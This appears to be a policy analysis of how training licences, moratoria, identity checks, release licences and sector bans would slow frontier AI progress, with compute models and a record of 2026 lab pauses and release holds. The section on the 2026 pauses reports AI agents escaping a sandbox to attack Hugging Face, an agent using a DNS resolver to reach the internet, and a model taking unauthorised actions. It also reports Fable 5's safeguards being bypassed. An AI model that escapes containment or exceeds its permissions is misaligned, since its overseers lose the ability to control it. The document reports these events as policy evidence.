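Suppose a lab spends nine months on each generation of models, with six months of experiments followed by a three-month training run that uses all its research chips. Without a licensing rule, it finishes new models in months 9, 18 and 27. Now suppose a regulator must approve each run and takes three months to decide. The finishing dates then depend on what the lab does while it waits.

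| What the lab does during each review | First model | Second model | Third model | Delay to the third model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 | 9 months |
| Experiments for the next generation, half as useful as usual | Month 12 | Month 22.5 | Month 33 | 6 months |
| Experiments for the next generation, as useful as usual | Month 12 | Month 21 | Month 30 | 3 months |
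| It applies three months early and finishes its experiments meanwhile | Month 9 | Month 18 | Month 27 | None |

If all work stops during each review, each generation loses three months and the losses add up. If researchers can use the review time fully, the lab loses three months only once, because it finishes each review with half of the next generation's experiments already done. A real lab would probably fall between these cases, since some experiments need the model that is waiting for its licence. The more a lab relies on each new model to do the research for the next one, the less it can achieve during a review.

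The last row requires the regulator to judge a run before the lab has settled its design. The regulator could avoid that problem by licensing companies instead of runs, as Blumenthal and Hawley proposed, but a company that already had a licence would then lose very little time.

The finishing dates also overstate how much capability the lab loses. If the lab's compute quadruples every year, a run that starts three months late can use about 1.4 times as many chips. The model that arrives in month 36 would therefore be stronger than the one the lab would otherwise have finished in month 27.

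As with a cap, a licence that covered only pre-training would leave a gap, because a lab could spend the review on post-training.

### The training pauses of 2026

No country has yet made frontier labs wait for a training licence. But two labs stopped some of their own training in 2026, and their accounts give an idea of how much work this interrupts.

On 20 July OpenAI discovered that AI agents it was testing were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026), thousands of agents had got out of their sandbox, a test environment meant to have no internet access, and hundreds had joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then stopped reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model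 learns by trial and error to earn a reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and let each kind of work resume once engineers had secured it.

On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, along with a significant number of smaller jobs. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not quantify them.

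The safeguards that OpenAI added may delay it more in the long run than the two-week pause did. The company estimates that monitoring its models takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (the running of models) that it monitors. If the same overhead applied to all of its research compute, software progress would be about 8% slower by Greenblatt's formula, so a year's worth of progress would take about a month longer. The actual slowdown should be smaller, since a lot of research compute goes to work that doesn't need this monitoring, such as pre-training.

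OpenAI paused again after 20 September, when an agent working on a search task found a way to send questions to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. An OpenAI employee said all inference for the company's most capable models would remain stopped until it had hardened its systems. Taken literally, this is a much broader halt than a pause in training, because the company's best AI agents couldn't do research either.

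Anthropic stopped training its unreleased models for several weeks in the summer, after two incidents of its own. In one, its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler called the pauses a good first step but said the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

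On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

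The AI Futures Project has modelled this last delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, and thinks the model slightly understates the effect. A delay of 2 to 3 days is about 5% to 7% of the six weeks for which Anthropic holds back the run.

The effect is small mainly because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Researchers can still improve algorithms and post-train existing models, using the chips that the run would have occupied. When the run starts, it will benefit from six more weeks of algorithmic progress and any chips that have arrived in the meantime. The lab loses six weeks' use of a better pre-trained model, which may not matter much. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing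 proposal*, think that today's pre-trained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher relatively efficiently.

Even 2 to 3 days could be an overestimate. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training some new models and would have spent these weeks on post-training anyway, which outsiders can't tell. On the other hand, the figure covers only the delayed run, and another commenter pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which would slow it further.

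### Lead over rivals and calendar date

Amodei describes the same six weeks as "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. This is compatible with the AI Futures Project's estimate, because Amodei is talking about Anthropic's lead over its rivals, while the estimate is about when a capability arrives.

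Suppose one lab would reach some capability at the start of June and its nearest rival at the start of August. If the leader loses six weeks, the capability arrives six weeks later and the lead shrinks from two months to under three weeks. If the leader loses three months, the rival gets there first, and the capability arrives only two months later. So a lab that pauses alone can't delay the frontier by more than its lead, unless its rivals depend on its discoveries. If both labs lose six weeks, the capability arrives six weeks later and the lead stays at two months.

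A six-week delay can therefore use up most of a company's lead while barely changing the date of a milestone. But Anthropic may not be giving up six weeks of lead. If the 2-to-3-day estimate is right, its research loses only a few days relative to its rivals'. Customers who compare the companies' newest models may still notice a six-week gap, which could cost Anthropic money.

The labs ask for common rules because there is a limit to what one lab can do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that signatories of the *Pacing the Frontier* letter acknowledge that no lab is in a position to slow down alone. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) says that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The pauses of 2026 are far shorter than that.

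### What the proposed moratoria would stop

The proposals for longer delays differ in whether they stop research as well as training runs, and in how they would end.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would stop the most training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would limit training runs to 10^24 operations, ruling out new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 (about 4×10^24) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5×10^24). Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, which amounts to a training licence, and could do smaller runs freely. People could keep using existing models.

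The agreement would also restrict research on algorithms, because they would keep improving under a fixed limit. To stop secret projects, it would ban keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The halt would last, potentially for decades, until developers could safely build superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks).

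The length of the delay would depend on which countries took part. Scher and colleagues think the United States might gain around six months by pausing alone before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China agreed to pause but didn't enforce the agreement elsewhere, it would probably be a couple of years before the next country reached the frontier. As with a pause by a single lab, the delay would be limited by the lead over the nearest competitor. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their proposed agreement does not yet exist.

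*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, also depends on a deal between the American and Chinese governments, which in the scenario delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Semafor described the plan as a temporary pause of frontier research. According to Axios' *First look*, several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly under verification and publish everything except their models' weights.

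The ten years in Plan A are part of a recommendation, and the AI Futures Project says it isn't predicting them. One commenter on the project's announcement doubted that the plan would achieve so much, worrying that researchers who share their ideas openly would discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reply was that the plan includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. Another commenter would rather let algorithms improve and heavily restrict the supply of chips, and thinks this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

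Lifland currently recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. The length of the pause would depend on the negotiations, but it would have to start soon to delay the early milestones, because Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down.

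Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because it could let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. He instead wants the government to have the power to block individual models that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. The government could block a model's release (a deployment-targeted rule), a frontier training run (a training-targeted rule) or a company's internal use of a model. The law would set no end date for a block, which would presumably last until the company had reduced the risk.

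A blocking power would probably cause less delay than a licence, even if the same officials applied the same safety standard. A licence holds up every model until the regulator answers, whereas a blocking power lets a lab go ahead unless the regulator acts, so a slow regulator causes delay only under a licence. Lifland supports giving the government a blocking power but expects contested decisions, because nobody can yet measure safety risks well.

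OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested something closer to a partial moratorium. Companies would commit to common limits on how good their pre-trained models may become until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The limits would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Post-training could continue, so Larsen and colleagues, who favour the proposal, think a durable slowdown would eventually need other limits too.

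### Would labs catch up afterwards?

A one-year moratorium may delay a milestone by less than a year, because labs could keep buying chips and improving algorithms while it lasts, then use everything they have accumulated once it ends. This accumulation is usually called an overhang. Some people oppose all moratoria because of it, since a sudden jump in capability could be more dangerous than steady progress.

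AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple models of what happens after a pause. In one, labs resume at the old rate from where they stopped, so a one-year pause sets them back by a year. In the other, they catch up to where they would have been, so the pause has no lasting effect on when they reach later milestones. AI Impacts expects the real outcome to fall somewhere between the two but doesn't know where.

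The table gives a rough estimate of what a one-year moratorium would do if it ended suddenly and labs could immediately use everything they had built up. The estimate is based on the growth rates given earlier, fourfold a year for training compute and tenfold for algorithms.

| What the moratorium stops | What keeps growing | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Chips and algorithms, at the usual rates | Almost none |
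| Large training runs, and algorithms improve half as fast without them | Chips, and algorithms more slowly | About 4 months |
| Large training runs and research on algorithms | Chips | About 7.5 months |
| Training runs, research and the purchase of chips | Nothing | 12 months |

In the third row, for example, labs end the year with four times as many chips. That increase is equivalent to about four and a half months of ordinary progress, which leaves a delay of seven and a half months. The second row uses Forethought's inference about frozen training runs.

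The delay can be shorter still if extra chips also speed up research after the pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed. In the model, the speed of capability research grows with the square root of research compute, and a lab's compute quadruples every year. If the lab does no capability research for the first 12 months and then returns to its usual allocation, it will then work twice as fast at each stage as it otherwise would have. Gan's equations imply that it finishes takeoff about 11 months after the pause ends, so the final milestone arrives about 5 months late.

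A regulator could prevent this by capping research compute when the moratorium ends. Gan calculates that a lab that starts a year late can follow its original path exactly with one eighth of its compute instead of one half. Every milestone would then come a full year late, and the lab could use the freed chips for safety research.

These calculations assume that a lab can use a sudden abundance of chips well, which is a major point of dispute. AI Impacts asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model of the same size would have been if trained in 2018. If it would have been almost as good, chips are what matters and labs would catch up quickly. If it would have been much weaker, labs need time to learn how to use the extra chips. For example, AI Impacts says a run of 10^28 operations would go better if the lab had done one of 10^27 a year earlier.

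A moratorium would also deprive labs of benefits that speed up their progress. Better models bring in revenue and investment, attract talented staff, produce user data and help with research. A lab that had not released a stronger model for a year would have less of all these, so AI Impacts considers full catch-up unrealistic.

The way a moratorium ends matters as much as its length. An overhang has no effect while the rule holds, and it does little harm if the government raises the limit gradually. A sudden end is more dangerous, and could come about if the law expires, a court strikes it down, or the government repeals it after a rival country makes an alarming advance. AI Impacts therefore advises anyone designing a training ceiling to plan what will follow it, such as a ceiling that rises slowly or safety audits of large runs.

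Leicht considers it a blunder to pause and resume later. The table supports that view for a ban that covers only training runs, because a government could put a great deal of political effort into it and get almost no delay. The table supports it less strongly for a moratorium that also restrains research and ends in a cap.

Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the faster progress later does more damage than the extra time does good, and that some rules never end suddenly. They also point out that almost every rule creates some kind of overhang. A research-compute cap leaves chips that a lab could move back to research, and a waiting period leaves models that a lab has built but not yet used. They are most concerned about unused algorithms, which other developers could steal or staff could leak, so a pause that lets these build up could speed up a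 lab's rivals. They would therefore limit research on pre-training algorithms as well as the runs themselves.

### Moratoria in other fields

Other technologies provide little evidence of catch-up after a ban. Across several hundred records of technological progress, the closest match to the predicted pattern is the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, while engineers kept improving aircraft engines. In 1963 a driver first broke the record in a jet-powered car, and the record rose very quickly for two years. But it didn't quite reach its old trend, and progress soon stalled again.

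Other candidates fit less well. Bandwidth in optical fibre stalled and then caught up, but it stalled because the next generation needed three technical changes at once, not because anyone had restricted it. During Prohibition in the United States (1920 to 1933), the industrial techniques that brewers could have used improved a lot. There are no good data on what alcohol cost to produce before and after the ban, but Americans drank less afterwards, which doesn't suggest that it suddenly became much cheaper.

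Catch-up may be rare for several reasons. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Investors and students lose interest in a field that might face another ban, and it takes years to win the students back. Restricting an industry also slows progress in its most important input if the industry is the main buyer of that input. AI companies buy most of the world's AI chips, so a long moratorium would probably slow the chip growth assumed in the first three rows of the table. A short one might not, because labs would still receive the chips they had already ordered.

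The best-known research moratorium concerned recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists, acting through the US National Academy of Sciences, asked researchers everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or DNA from animal viruses. Researchers generally complied. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the moratorium with safety precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments, and advised against a few experiments altogether. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the research it funded, and it later relaxed them.

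The moratorium lasted seven months, and researchers waited almost two years for the final guidelines. The moratorium had little visible effect on the field's pace. Genentech, one of the first companies to commercialise the technique, opened in 1976, and scientists produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978. Nobody knows whether they would have done so sooner without the moratorium. But most of the field's work continued in the meantime, so the case is more like a licence that lets experiments continue during the review than a complete halt.

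It was also easier to keep than a moratorium on AI training would be. The leading researchers proposed it themselves, the field was small, and no companies were yet competing to sell products. Frontier labs have billions of dollars at stake, so a government couldn't rely on their goodwill for long.

The US government's pause in funding for gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous or more transmissible, lasted much longer. It covered work on influenza, SARS and MERS from October 2014 to December 2017, when officials replaced it with case-by-case review of proposed projects. If a moratorium on AI training ended the same way, a licensing system would replace it, and the reviews would continue to add delay.

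## Would identity checks, release licences and sector bans slow progress directly?

Identity checks, release licences and sector bans do not directly take chips or time away from a lab's research, whereas a training licence or a moratorium does. They can still affect research indirectly, though most of these effects are small. Customers may stop using some chips, which would speed research up by freeing those chips for it. Engineers may have to work on compliance, and the lab may receive less data from users.

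### Identity checks

Anthropic already checks the identity of some users for a few purposes, such as access to certain capabilities. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users who are prompted must show a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The check typically takes under five minutes, and an outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports that Anthropic has not said what percentage of users will be checked.

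An identity check costs the lab very little. The lab has to build the prompts, pay Persona and handle appeals, but the check needs almost no compute. The lab also loses some users. Anthropic doesn't accept student cards or digital driving licences, and it may ban people who turn out to be under 18 or in a country it doesn't serve. Others will refuse to hand over an ID. Wisconsin's governor, Tony Evers, vetoed a state age-verification bill in April 2026 because of the privacy risks.

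A law requiring checks could cover many more people. New York legislators passed a bill in June 2026 that would make operators of companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, use age assurance to find out which users are minors (MultiState, *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*, 2026). Vetted access is stricter, because the lab offers a model, or a version with weaker safeguards, only to customers it has approved. The lab needs staff to review applications, and it may shut out most of the market. But in each case the lab keeps the model and all its chips.

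Know-your-customer rules for cloud providers look similar but can affect research, because some customers rent chips to train models. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) borrows the idea from banking. Under its possible requirements, a provider would identify the customer, ask what the compute is for, and watch for usage that suggests training when the customer described another purpose. A bill in the U.S. Congress (2026) would require American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and determine whether certain foreign entities are training AI models in American data centres.

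One rule of this kind is already in force. In November 2026 BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, acted to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting chips in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold for significant compute is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure used in US export rules, or roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

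For a Chinese lab that rents chips abroad, this rule works like a cap on compute, so the earlier estimates for research compute apply. It doesn't reduce the compute available to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. As long as those companies lead, the rule changes how far behind the Chinese labs are but not when the most capable systems arrive.

### Release licences

The most detailed American proposal for government power over releases is the *Advanced AI Framework*, which the AI lab Anthropic published in June 2026. It would apply to developers of models that take more than 10^25 operations to train, if those developers also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The framework covers four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

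A company above the thresholds would have to:

- publish a safety framework and certify every year that it complies with it;
- publish a system card, a document on a model's capabilities and tests, when it releases a materially more capable model;
- publish a report on its overall level of risk at least every six months;
- regularly give an independent evaluator access to its most capable models and an unredacted copy of that report;
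- run a security programme with regular penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in;
- report critical safety incidents to the government within 15 days.

An agency could act if a company failed to publish the required documents, if its evaluator was unqualified or too close to the company, if the evaluator had too little time or access, or if the company's models posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite their safeguards. It could fine the company or stop it from deploying further models until the company corrected the violation. In extreme cases it could restrict models already on the market. Anthropic suggests several limits on this power, such as making the agency go to court for each remedy.

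None of the remedies stops a training run, because they all apply to deployment. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the scheme to the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of aircraft and says the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail safety standards. He did not extend the proposal to training runs until November, as described earlier.

A slow release licence would leave the public with older models while the lab carried on, unless the licence also covered the lab's own use. The lab could still use an unreleased model to write code, run experiments and produce training data. The comparison with aircraft, or with drugs, which Amodei also mentions, can therefore mislead people about the speed of progress. He says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through regulators in the United States or Europe, but a drug company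 can't use an unapproved drug to invent the next one.

Other proposals would interfere less with releases. Under OpenAI's, the evaluator could not block a deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A Senate bill, S.5061, would give the National Security Agency access to frontier models at least 21 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. A lab could probably use most of those three weeks for its own final tests. The FRONTIER Act, also in Congress, would require transparency and incident reports from anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and annual audits from larger developers. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes it as mainly a visibility bill, though it includes an emergency power.

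Compliance would be cheap for the largest labs. If the duties in Anthropic's framework took 50 people at $500,000 each, the $25 million total would be 5% of revenue for a company just above the threshold, but about 0.25% of what Anthropic spent on compute in a single quarter of 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse the company of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance, and these figures give that accusation some support. But the thresholds exempt small developers, so the burden would be heaviest for medium-sized ones.

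### Sector bans

Lawmakers have recently shifted from regulating AI developers to regulating particular uses of AI, most clearly in mental health. Five American states passed laws restricting AI therapy chatbots in 2026, joining Illinois and Nevada, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). Most of these laws rely on the states' existing authority to license therapists. Colorado's law also limits what licensed professionals may do with AI.

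A New York State Senate bill would prohibit AI companions from using features it defines as unsafe with minors. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns that they could leave companies with a patchwork of rules. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that screen job candidates with automated tools to commission a yearly bias audit. The employer pays most of the cost of the audit, rather than the lab whose model the tool may use.

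A lab that sells a general-purpose model can respond to a state ban by blocking the use in that state or by applying the strictest state's rule everywhere. Either way, it needs lawyers to follow the laws and classifiers that can tell a therapy session from an ordinary conversation about a bad day. Differences between states add to this work. Lopopolo (2026), in *U.S. states are all over the map*, finds that six states have regulated therapy chatbots in four different ways, so a product can be legal in one state and expose its maker to criminal charges in another.

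These bans don't affect any input to research, and they probably remove only a small share of conversations from the lab's servers. Anthropic found in 2025 that people sought emotional support, advice or companionship in 2.9% of their conversations with Claude, and OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) put relationships and personal reflection at about 1.9% of messages. A ban on AI in software development could matter more, because it would apply to the lab's own engineers as well as its customers, which in practice would make it a rule on internal deployment.

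### Where the customers' chips go

When a restriction leads customers to use a model less, the lab may move the chips that served them to research, which would speed up frontier progress.

In the example budget, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research and 19% to customers. If a government banned all sales and the lab moved the whole 19% to research, research would get 83% of compute, about 1.3 times its old level. By Greenblatt's formula, software progress would be about 12% faster (1.3^0.45 ≈ 1.12). An identity check that drove away 5% of usage would free less than one percentage point of compute for research and speed up software progress by about 0.7%.

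The effect is larger for a lab that devotes more of its compute to customers. Gan uses a reference budget with 50% for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. The table applies Greenblatt's formula to both budgets, assuming all the freed chips go to research. The figures in days show how much sooner a lab would finish software progress that would otherwise take a year.

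| Share of customer usage that the rule removes | Example budget (64% research, 19% customers) | Gan's reference budget (50% research, 45% customers) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% faster, 2 days | 2% faster, 7 days |
| 20% | 2.6% faster, 9 days | 8% faster, 26 days |
| 50% | 6% faster, 22 days | 18% faster, 56 days |
| 100% | 12% faster, 40 days | 33% faster, 92 days |

Real labs' budgets seem to fall between or near these. Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, and about 60% of Anthropic's in 2025. Anthropic's registration statement, a financial filing, implies that serving paying customers accounted for at most 38% of its compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026.

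The last row is an upper limit that no existing proposal would reach. A release licence holds back only the new model, so customers can keep using the old ones. Most sector bans and identity checks would remove much less than half of usage. But if a government responded to an incident by closing chatbots to the public for a year, the next generation of models could arrive one to three months earlier, provided the lab could still pay for its chips.

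The lab might also have better uses for the chips than research. Anthropic's filing says that demand for compute has historically exceeded available capacity, so other customers could replace those lost to an identity check. OpenAI made a choice of this kind in 2026, when it decided to close its video app Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora had been using a lot of compute while every frontier company was short of it for both research and commercial work. The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026* reports that OpenAI wanted to shift compute towards coding tools and enterprise customers.

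It was OpenAI's own decision, and other customers were waiting for the chips. If all sales were banned, no other customers would be waiting. The chips might also be a poor fit for research. Anthropic describes its compute as a single pool that it can direct to any use, but warns in the same filing that some leased or dedicated infrastructure may be poorly suited to its needs if those needs change.

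The simplest version of the AI Futures Project's proposed pause would slow research by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers and leave idle whatever they couldn't sell. A sales ban would do the opposite, so a government that wanted to restrict both customer access and research would also need to cap research compute.

### Costs that reach research

Several effects work in the other direction and could cancel a small speedup.

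**Staff.** By Greenblatt's formula, a lab that moved 2% of its research labour to compliance would slow its software progress by about 1.1%. The identity check that freed 5% of customer compute would have no net effect if it also took 1.2% of research labour. But most compliance work needs lawyers, security engineers and evaluation specialists, and a rich lab can hire more of them. Compliance slows research most when a regulator asks about a model that only the people who built it understand.

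**Safeguards.** Safeguard classifiers take 4% of compute in the example budget. If regulators required much heavier screening, that share might rise to 11%. If the extra 7 points all came from research, research would fall from 64% to 57% of compute and software progress would slow by about 5%. If they came from compute that serves customers, research wouldn't slow. A lab that is free to choose will probably take some from each.

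Classifiers also need less compute when customers use the models less. In the example, they use about a fifth as much compute as the serving they monitor, both before and after the shift away from research. A ban that removed all customers would therefore free up to 4 more percentage points of compute for research, raising the speedup in the table from 12% to about 15%.

**User data.** Labs learn from what users ask, where models fail and which answers people prefer. In the example budget, customer use that feeds back into training takes only 2% of compute, but it could matter much more to the lab than that share suggests. Nobody has published an estimate of how much this feedback contributes to a frontier model's capability. An identity check would reduce the feedback only slightly. A release licence would deprive the lab of feedback on its newest model, where it probably matters most, though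 users of older models would still supply some.

Safety work could suffer more than capabilities. Gan assumes that half of a lab's safety learning, such as what it learns from studying its deployed models, needs no dedicated compute, and that the other half grows with the square root of the lab's safety compute. If a release ban eliminated the first half completely, the lab would have to quadruple its safety compute, from 5% to 20%, to keep learning at the old rate. A ban would probably eliminate only part of that half.

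A lab has less reason to train a model that it may not be allowed to sell. Amodei grants that regulation can "indirectly disincentivize innovation". The size of the effect depends on how likely a block is. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and the resulting model would earn $3 billion over nine months, before something better replaces it. A 21-day wait that shortened its time on sale would cost the lab about $230 million, and a 10% chance of a permanent block would cost $300 million on average. Neither would make the run unprofitable. The chance of a block would have to exceed two thirds for the lab to lose money on average.

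A lab that can use the model in its own research has a further reason to train it, and a release licence doesn't weaken that reason. Labs would also respond to a licence by changing what they build, for example by spending more on making a model pass the licence's tests. Anthropic's framework would give them a particularly strong reason to do so, because one violation could stop the release of every further covered model until the company corrected it.

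A release licence could therefore discourage a company that sells models but does little AI research with them, while hardly affecting a lab whose main aim is to automate research. Most of the companies closest to the frontier have that aim.

### Taking compute from customers or from research

Gan's model makes the difference between the two kinds of rule precise. It uses the same 18-month takeoff as Gan's model of a moratorium, running from the Automated Coder milestone to top-expert-dominating AI. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over the period, at the rate

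dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^0.5

K is the lab's total compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share that goes to capability research. φ is research productivity, which rises tenfold over the period because better models do research faster.

Gan's research equation doesn't include the shares of compute for safety research and for customers. If the lab moves compute from customers to safety research, x stays the same and so does the date of every capability level. This result follows directly from how Gan writes the equation, and it holds in reality only as far as chips serving customers contribute nothing to research.

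If the lab takes the compute from capability research, x falls and the lab reaches every later milestone with a delay. Halving the research share multiplies the speed of research at any given capability and date by 0.71. The lab then finishes in month 22.1 instead of month 18, a delay of 4.1 months. The delay would be 7.5 months if the lab's total compute didn't grow. Growth shortens it because the slowed lab has more chips by the time it reaches the later levels.

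In Gan's main example, a regulator limits customers' loss to 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive during the period. Safety research could then rise from 5% to 14.8% of compute, with the customer share falling from 45% to 35.2%. Research would stay at 50%, so milestone dates would not change. In the model, this cuts the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 58%, or to 51% if the lab does much of the safety work early. These probabilities come from an illustration by the AI Futures Project, and Gan does not present them as estimates. If the 9.8 percentage points of compute came from research instead, Gan's equations imply that the lab would finish about 1.2 months late.

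Gan does not conclude that safety compute should always come from customers. Slowing research also hurts customers, because better models reach them later. The loss is larger if the chips that research needed can serve customers after takeoff. Under the reference budget, taking safety compute from customers causes the smaller loss if they can use those chips. Once research takes more than about 64% of compute, taking safety compute from research causes the smaller loss, however many of those chips customers can use. According to Anthropic's filing, at least 73% of its spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64%.

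Several of Gan's assumptions matter for a crackdown on deployment:

- **A ceiling on research.** The research share can never rise above 50%, so freed customer compute can go to safety research but not to capability research. The model therefore excludes the speedup described above by assumption. In a real crackdown, nothing in an identity check or a sector ban would impose such a ceiling.
- **Fixed chips.** The lab has the same total compute whatever its customers do. Gan defends this over a window of about 30 months, because labs buy chips well in advance and Anthropic says it gets most of its compute under multi-year commitments. Over a longer period, the revenue that a rule removes would matter.
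- **One lab and no prices.** Rivals appear only as a deadline that limits how late any milestone may be.
- **Perfect enforcement.** The regulator can see how the lab uses its compute and can make it keep to the required shares.
- **No overlap between safety and capabilities.** In the main version, safety research doesn't advance capabilities. Gan relaxes this in a separate exercise, and finds that the overlap matters more to a regulator than uncertainty about how productive safety research is.

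The equation works for any research share, so the ceiling is easy to remove. If customers lost a twentieth of their usage and the lab moved the freed 2.25 points to research, it would finish takeoff about a week early. If a sales ban let it move all 45 points, it would finish after about 14.6 months, or 3.4 months early.

Extra safety research would also bring the dates forward, because some of it advances capabilities. At the ratio the AI Futures Project assumes for its own proposal, the 9.8 points of extra safety research in Gan's example would have the same effect as about 2 points of capability research, and the lab would finish roughly six days early. So even a rule that took compute from customers and required the lab to spend all of it on safety could slightly speed up frontier progress.

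## What happened when model releases were held back in 2026?

American labs withdrew or held back frontier models three times in 2026. The US government ordered Anthropic to restrict two models and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of another. In the third case, Anthropic paused its own releases without government involvement. These episodes are the closest thing so far to a test of whether restricting releases slows a lab's research.

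| Models | Period | Basis | Who could use them meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June to 1 July | Export-control order | No customers until 26 June, then some American organisations (Mythos 5 only) |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | 26 June to 9 July | Government request | About 20 partners |
| Anthropic's next frontier models | Announced 30 November, no end date | The company's own decision | Customers keep the models already on sale |

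### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of vetted partners for defensive cybersecurity. By 12 June the government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the administration first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and turned to export controls when that failed.

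The order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. If Anthropic had already verified its customers' nationalities, it might have been able to keep serving Americans.

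The order was legally a licence requirement. BIS can tell a company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular export, and it used such a letter to require Anthropic to get one before giving any foreign national access. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

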